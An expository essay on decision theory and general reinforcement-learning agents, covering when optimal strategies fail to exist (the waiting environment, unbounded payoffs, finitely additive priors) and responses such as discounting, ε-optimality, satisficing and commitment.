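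### Paying for ignorance when utility is bounded

If utility is bounded and beliefs are countably additive, Good's equality always holds. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (2008) find that an agent might pay not to see free data if its beliefs are only finitely additive.

For example, suppose an agent gives a hypothesis H probability 1/2 and can observe a positive whole number N. If H is true, N equals n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If H is false, the agent considers every positive whole number equally likely, so each has probability 0. This second distribution violates countable additivity.

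Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that gains 1 if H is true and loses 2 if H is false. The bet's expected utility is now −0.5, so the agent turns it down. If the agent first observes N, whatever number it sees had a positive probability if H is true and probability 0 if H is false. By Bayes' rule, the agent becomes certain of H and accepts the bet. The agent can foresee that it will accept whatever N turns out to be, but it still values accepting in all cases at −0.5, so it would give up any amount of utility less than 0.5 to avoid seeing N.

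One of the possible results of the observation is certain to occur, but their probabilities add up to only 1/2. Good's equality fails for that reason, not because any utility is large. The agent also violates the countable sure-thing principle, because the bet is better than nothing given each value of N but worse than nothing overall. If there were only finitely many possible results, their probabilities would have to add up to 1, and Good's theorem would hold.

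## When no strategy is best

Even when every strategy has a finite expected utility, there may be no strategy with the highest expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, that gives a reward only when the agent first takes action 1. If this happens at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t, so acting at step 2 yields 0.5, acting at step 10 yields 0.9 and acting at step 1,000 yields 0.999. The agent doesn't discount later rewards, so it would always get more by taking action 1 one step later, but if it never takes action 1 it gets nothing.

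The environment involves no chance, the agent may know exactly how it works, and utility always lies between 0 and 1. Some strategies give a utility as close to 1 as one likes, but none reaches it. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

### The existence theorem

Some strategy has the highest expected utility, whatever the agent believes, if there are finitely many actions and percepts at each step and utility is continuous, so that what happens late enough hardly affects it. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for sums of discounted rewards in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), and Wyeth and Hutter extend it to all continuous utility functions.

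The proof first shows that the space of strategies is compact, which means that every infinite sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges to a strategy in the space. Two strategies are close if they prescribe the same actions for a long time. Lattimore and Hutter define the distance between them as e⁻ᵀ, where T is the first step at which they differ after some history. In any infinite sequence of strategies, infinitely many agree on the first step, because there are only finitely many ways to behave at that step. Infinitely many of those also agree on the second step, and so on. The agreed behaviour at all the steps together defines a strategy, and the sequence contains strategies that match it for as many steps as one likes, so a subsequence converges to it.

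Strategies that agree for many steps have close expected utilities. Let δₜ be the largest possible difference in utility between two histories that share their first t steps. If δₜ didn't shrink to zero, there would be some c > 0 such that, for every t, some history of length t had continuations differing in utility by more than c. Any beginning of such a history has the same property, so these histories form an infinite tree. Each has only finitely many possible next steps, so we can trace an infinite path by starting at the root and always moving to a history with infinitely many descendants in the tree. After any number of steps along this path, the possible utilities still differ by more than c, which contradicts continuity. So δₜ shrinks to zero. Two strategies that agree for t steps give every history of length t the same probability, so their expected utilities differ by at most δₜ.

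A best strategy exists if the space of strategies is compact and expected utility is continuous on it. Some sequence of strategies has expected utilities that approach the least upper bound. Because the space is compact, the sequence accumulates at some strategy, and because expected utility is continuous, that strategy's expected utility equals the bound. This result is the extreme value theorem.

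In the waiting environment, the strategy "act at step n" converges to "never act" as n grows. Its utility approaches 1, but never acting has utility 0, so utility isn't continuous.

The theorem holds for any prior, including universal priors. If histories can end, as with a semimeasure, Wyeth and Hutter require utility to be continuous over finite histories as well. A continuous utility function is also bounded and measurable here, so continuity guarantees measurability, integrability and the existence of a best strategy.

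### What discounting does

The usual way to get continuity is to discount later rewards, as Leike does with rewards between 0 and 1. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where each reward counts for a fixed fraction γ of what it would have counted for one step earlier. Scaled so that the maximum is 1, utility is then

(1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Everything after step t has a total weight of γᵗ. For γ = 0.9, the weight left after step 44 is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, so nothing that happens later can change utility by as much as 0.01. For γ = 0.99, it takes 459 steps to get below 0.01.

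Utility is continuous whenever the weights have a finite sum, even if they don't shrink geometrically, because the weight left after step t shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, if the reward at step t has weight 1/t², an agent at step t must look about 99t steps ahead to cover 99% of the remaining weight, so its horizon grows over time.

Discounting gives the waiting environment a best strategy. With γ = 0.9, acting at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − 1/t), up to a constant factor. This is 0.540 at step 3, 0.547 at step 4 and 0.525 at step 5, so the agent should act at step 4. With γ = 0.999, it should act at step 32. In general, waiting from step t to step t + 1 increases the discounted value as long as t² is less than 1/(1 − γ), so the best step gets later without limit as γ approaches 1. Discounting is fine for an agent that prefers earlier rewards, but an agent that doesn't care when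 its reward arrives would be changing its preferences to get a best strategy.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013) require only that the expected discounted reward still to come after step t shrinks to zero uniformly as t grows, so that for late enough t it is small under every strategy at once. The weights need not have a finite sum. An earlier version, *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), required the remaining reward to shrink to zero only for each strategy separately. The waiting environment shows that this earlier condition is too weak. Under "act at step 50", no reward is left after step 50, and under "never act" there is never any reward. Each strategy therefore meets the 2011 condition, but no strategy is best. The 2013 condition excludes this environment because, however late it gets, some strategy still has a reward of nearly 1 to come. Capping the total reward would not exclude it, because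 its total reward never exceeds 1.

A chance that the offer will expire can have the same effect as discounting. Lattimore and Hutter mention that one can justify geometric discounting by assuming that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. If the offer in the waiting environment has a 10% chance of expiring between one step and the next, the calculation is the same as for γ = 0.9, and the agent should act at step 4.

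But suppose the agent isn't sure that the offer can expire. If it gives equal probability to a 10% chance of expiry per step and to no expiry at all, it should act at step 6, for an expected utility of about 0.66. If its probability that the offer can expire is below about 0.22, waiting longer eventually becomes worthwhile again, so there is no best strategy. When utility isn't continuous, whether a best strategy exists can depend on the exact probabilities in the agent's prior.

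### Options without a limit

Suppose the agent's only choice is to name a positive whole number n, which gives a utility of 1 − 1/n. Utility is continuous here, since the first action determines it. But there are infinitely many actions, and the strategies "name 1", "name 2", "name 3" and so on don't converge to any strategy. Again the utilities approach 1 but none reaches it, so no strategy is best.

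The waiting environment is the same problem with one more option, "never", which is worth 0. If never acting were worth 1 instead, it would be the best strategy. There is no best strategy here because utility drops at the limit. An upward jump at the limit doesn't cause this problem. For example, if the agent loses 1 the first time it takes action 1 and loses nothing if it never does, utility is also discontinuous, but never acting is best.

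Having infinitely many actions doesn't always rule out a best choice either. If the agent can name any number from 0 to 1 and its utility is that number, its best choice is 1, but if it may name only numbers below 1, it has no best choice. Leike suggests that compact sets of actions and percepts, in place of finite ones, might still guarantee an optimal strategy, or at least an ε-optimal one.

Having infinitely many percepts causes less trouble than having infinitely many actions. If there are countably many percepts and finitely many actions, and utility is bounded and continuous, a best strategy still exists. At each step we can choose finitely many percepts to keep so that the total probability of the rest, over all steps, is as small as we like whatever the agent does. The proof of the theorem works for the remaining histories, and the others hardly affect expected utility because utility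 is bounded. With a continuum of percepts, another problem is that the best rule may not be measurable.

### Payoffs without a bound

Suppose the agent can name any number n and get a utility of n. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives this example with dollars, for someone whose utility is linear in money. Each option has a finite utility, but the least upper bound of these utilities is infinite. No strategy is even ε-optimal in the usual sense, because no finite number is within ε of infinity.

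The agent can give itself a St Petersburg gamble by choosing n at random, but any number it draws is finite, and the agent could have named a larger one.

The same thing can happen with two actions and modest daily rewards. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a puzzle called "Trumped", adapted from a 1997 paper by Arntzenius and David McCarthy. Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him a day in Hell followed by two days in Heaven, after which he will return to Purgatory for ever. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. At the end of his day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. If he accepts n times and then stops, he spends n more days in Heaven than in Hell. But he always has the same reason to accept once more, so he keeps accepting and spends eternity in Hell.

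Another of their puzzles removes the delay. A bank offers Donald ten numbered roubles at 12:00, ten more at 12:30, ten more at 12:45 and so on, with infinitely many offers before 1:00. Each time he accepts, he has to burn the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. He has 9n roubles after accepting n offers, but if he accepts them all, he has none at 1:00, because he has burned every rouble by then.

Lattimore and Hutter note that without their condition on late rewards, even ε-optimal strategies need not exist. This makes unbounded payoffs a more serious problem than the waiting environment. An agent in the waiting environment loses less than 0.001 units of utility by acting at step 1,000 instead of step 1,000,000, while an agent with unbounded payoffs loses 999 million units by naming a million when it could have named a billion.

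### Taking nearly the best

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a wine called EverBetter, which keeps improving for as long as it stays in the bottle. An immortal owner always has a reason to wait another day, but will never drink the wine if they keep waiting. Most people would probably say that it is reasonable to drink it after some very long time, even though drinking it a day later would have been better. If they are right, a rational agent may sometimes choose an option while knowing that another is better.

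A strategy is ε-optimal if its expected utility is within ε of the least upper bound. If that bound is finite, an ε-optimal strategy exists for every ε above zero. In the waiting environment, acting at step 100 yields 0.99, and no other strategy can improve on it by as much as 0.01. But the agent still has to choose ε, and its preferences and beliefs don't determine which value to choose. The rule also gives no reason to stop at 0.99 when waiting until step 200 would yield 0.995 with no penalty for the delay.

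Being ε-optimal at the start also doesn't guarantee good choices later. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and a strategy gets utility 0 after a percept that has probability 0.005. This lowers expected utility at the start by at most 0.005, but once the percept arrives, the loss may be as large as 1. Leike therefore calls a strategy ε-optimal only if it is within ε of the best achievable value after every history. A strategy that is exactly optimal at the start is already optimal after every history that has positive probability under it.

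Even under the stronger definition, an agent that keeps revising its plan may never act. At the start it may plan to act at step 100. At step 100 it may plan to act at step 200 instead, which is also within 0.01 of the bound and better than acting at once. At step 200 it may postpone again, to step 400. If it continues this way, it never acts, even though each plan is ε-optimal when the agent adopts it.

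Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term, had in mind agents for whom finding and comparing options takes time and effort. That reason doesn't apply to someone who already knows that drinking the wine a day later would be better. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a stronger claim, that it can be rational to turn down a better option even if it is freely available. EverBetter wine seems to support his claim, since anyone who drinks it has to turn down the better option of waiting another day.

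Satisficing applies even when the least upper bound is infinite, but the agent then needs a standard for "good enough". Meacham adopts one so that he can still say what an agent ought to do when no option is best. The agent may choose any option within 10⁻ᵏ of the least upper bound or, if there is no finite bound, any option worth at least 10ᵏ, for some large k.

The second half of this rule depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale. Adding 10ᵏ to every utility doesn't change any preference, but the agent may then name any number, including 1. Changing the unit moves both thresholds. A satisficer could instead set the standard relative to something concrete, such as a comfortable life, but must then explain why that is enough for an agent that always wants more.

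Meacham also mentions a more modest approach, on which decision theory only ranks the options and doesn't pick one. This avoids an arbitrary threshold. Accepting ten deals ranks above accepting nine, and accepting a finite number ranks above accepting for ever, but the ranking doesn't determine when Donald should stop.

### Committing to a deadline

An agent that keeps finding reasons to wait could set a device to act for it at step 100. The device ensures that the plan is carried out, but the agent still has to choose a deadline, and every deadline is worse than the one after it. This is in effect the same problem as naming a number. If the device has a three-digit display, the best setting is 999, because there are only finitely many settings. Physical limits on an agent may often produce a best option in this way, although that option then depends on incidental details such as the number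 of digits.

Without a device, the agent in the waiting environment can't even predict its own behaviour consistently. Suppose that from step 2 onward it always makes the better choice, given what it would do later. At each step, it should wait if it would act later, and act if it wouldn't, since waiting would then yield nothing. So if it would act at some step n, it must not act at any step after n. But then at step n + 1 it would have no later action to wait for and should act, which is a contradiction. If it would never act, it should act at step 2, which is also a contradiction.

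Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a conflict can't arise under their conditions, even for an agent whose discounting changes over time. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, and look for a strategy from which no player would want to deviate alone (a subgame-perfect equilibrium). If all rewards stop after some step, they can find such a strategy by working backwards. They do this for later and later cut-offs, then use compactness to obtain a limit strategy that works for the original problem.

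In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent receives a reward of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on for acting at step 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it cares only about the current reward and the next one. At step 1, it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, it prefers to wait for 3/4. It never collects anything, although at every step it has a best plan according to its preferences at the time. If it foresees this, there are two equilibria. Acting at odd steps yields 1/2 and acting at even steps yields 2/3, so the agent at step 1 would do well to choose the second. Lattimore and Hutter count this lack of a unique answer as another reason to use discount weights that don't change as the agent ages.

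Commitment matters in a different way for Eve, who takes too many pieces of Satan's apple. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and being expelled from the Garden is worth −10. If she takes every piece, she gets 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 if she takes none. Unlike the agent in the waiting environment, she can predict exactly what she will do, because taking one more piece is better whatever she does later.

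Arntzenius and colleagues blame her inability to bind herself, not decision theory. If she can bind herself, they recommend taking some large finite number of pieces. Taking one more would be better, so they accept a dominated choice when every good option is dominated.

Meacham distinguishes two possible meanings of "binding". An agent might have extra options, such as the device with a timer, that take it straight to the result of a plan. Or it might have the willpower to carry out whatever it planned. He argues that Arntzenius and his co-authors must mean extra options, because willpower would not help an agent that always follows decision theory. Such an agent can't carry out a plan that tells it to refuse a piece it would do better to take.

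Meacham rejects the principle behind their defence, which is that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. He points out that the principle would affect several other disputes, including the argument that a decision theory is better if its followers tend to end up richer. He also compares it to earlier attempts to excuse a theory's bad results by saying they wouldn't arise if the agent could randomise. Agents often can't bind themselves, and it seems fair to expect a decision theory to cover those cases.

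*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes a general pattern behind cases like Eve's, in which each choice in an infinite sequence seems reasonable, but the choices converge on one whose utility is far below the limit of the others' utilities. The agent is then vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that takes its money and leaves it where it began. For instance, someone who plans to drink the EverBetter wine in year 1 might pay a small fee to move the date to year 2, then a smaller fee to move it to year 3, and so on. After infinitely many trades, they plan never to drink it, and would pay to go back to year 1. Their preferences are not circular, though people usually take such behaviour as a sign of circular preferences.

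### Whether every choice is irrational

If rationality requires choosing the best option and there isn't one, every choice is irrational. Philosophers call this a rational dilemma, and Slote discussed the possibility in 1989. Accepting that such dilemmas exist avoids the need to choose a threshold and keeps the principle that one should never take an option when a better one is available.

One objection is that nobody can meet such a requirement. The owner of the wine has made no mistake in reasoning, but will be irrational whatever happens because the wine is so good. A defender of the requirement can reply that the situation is at fault, but then calling the agent irrational no longer implies that the agent should have done something else.

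The verdict that every choice is irrational is also too coarse. It doesn't distinguish someone who names 1 from someone who names a trillion, although their utilities are 1 and a trillion. One could add that some irrational choices are much worse than others, but this brings back the ranking of options and the question of when a choice is good enough to make.

Another possibility is that Donald is rational each time he accepts another day in Hell, but his series of decisions as a whole is irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this view because people face decisions one at a time, so a rule about whole series would give Donald no reason to refuse any particular deal. They hold that if each of his choices is rational, decision theory provides no grounds for criticising him.

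Their argument is less persuasive for an agent that chooses a complete strategy at the start. That agent decides on the whole series at once, so it can rule out "accept every deal" as a bad strategy. It has a very good reason to pick some large finite number of deals instead, even though it has no reason to pick that number over the next one.
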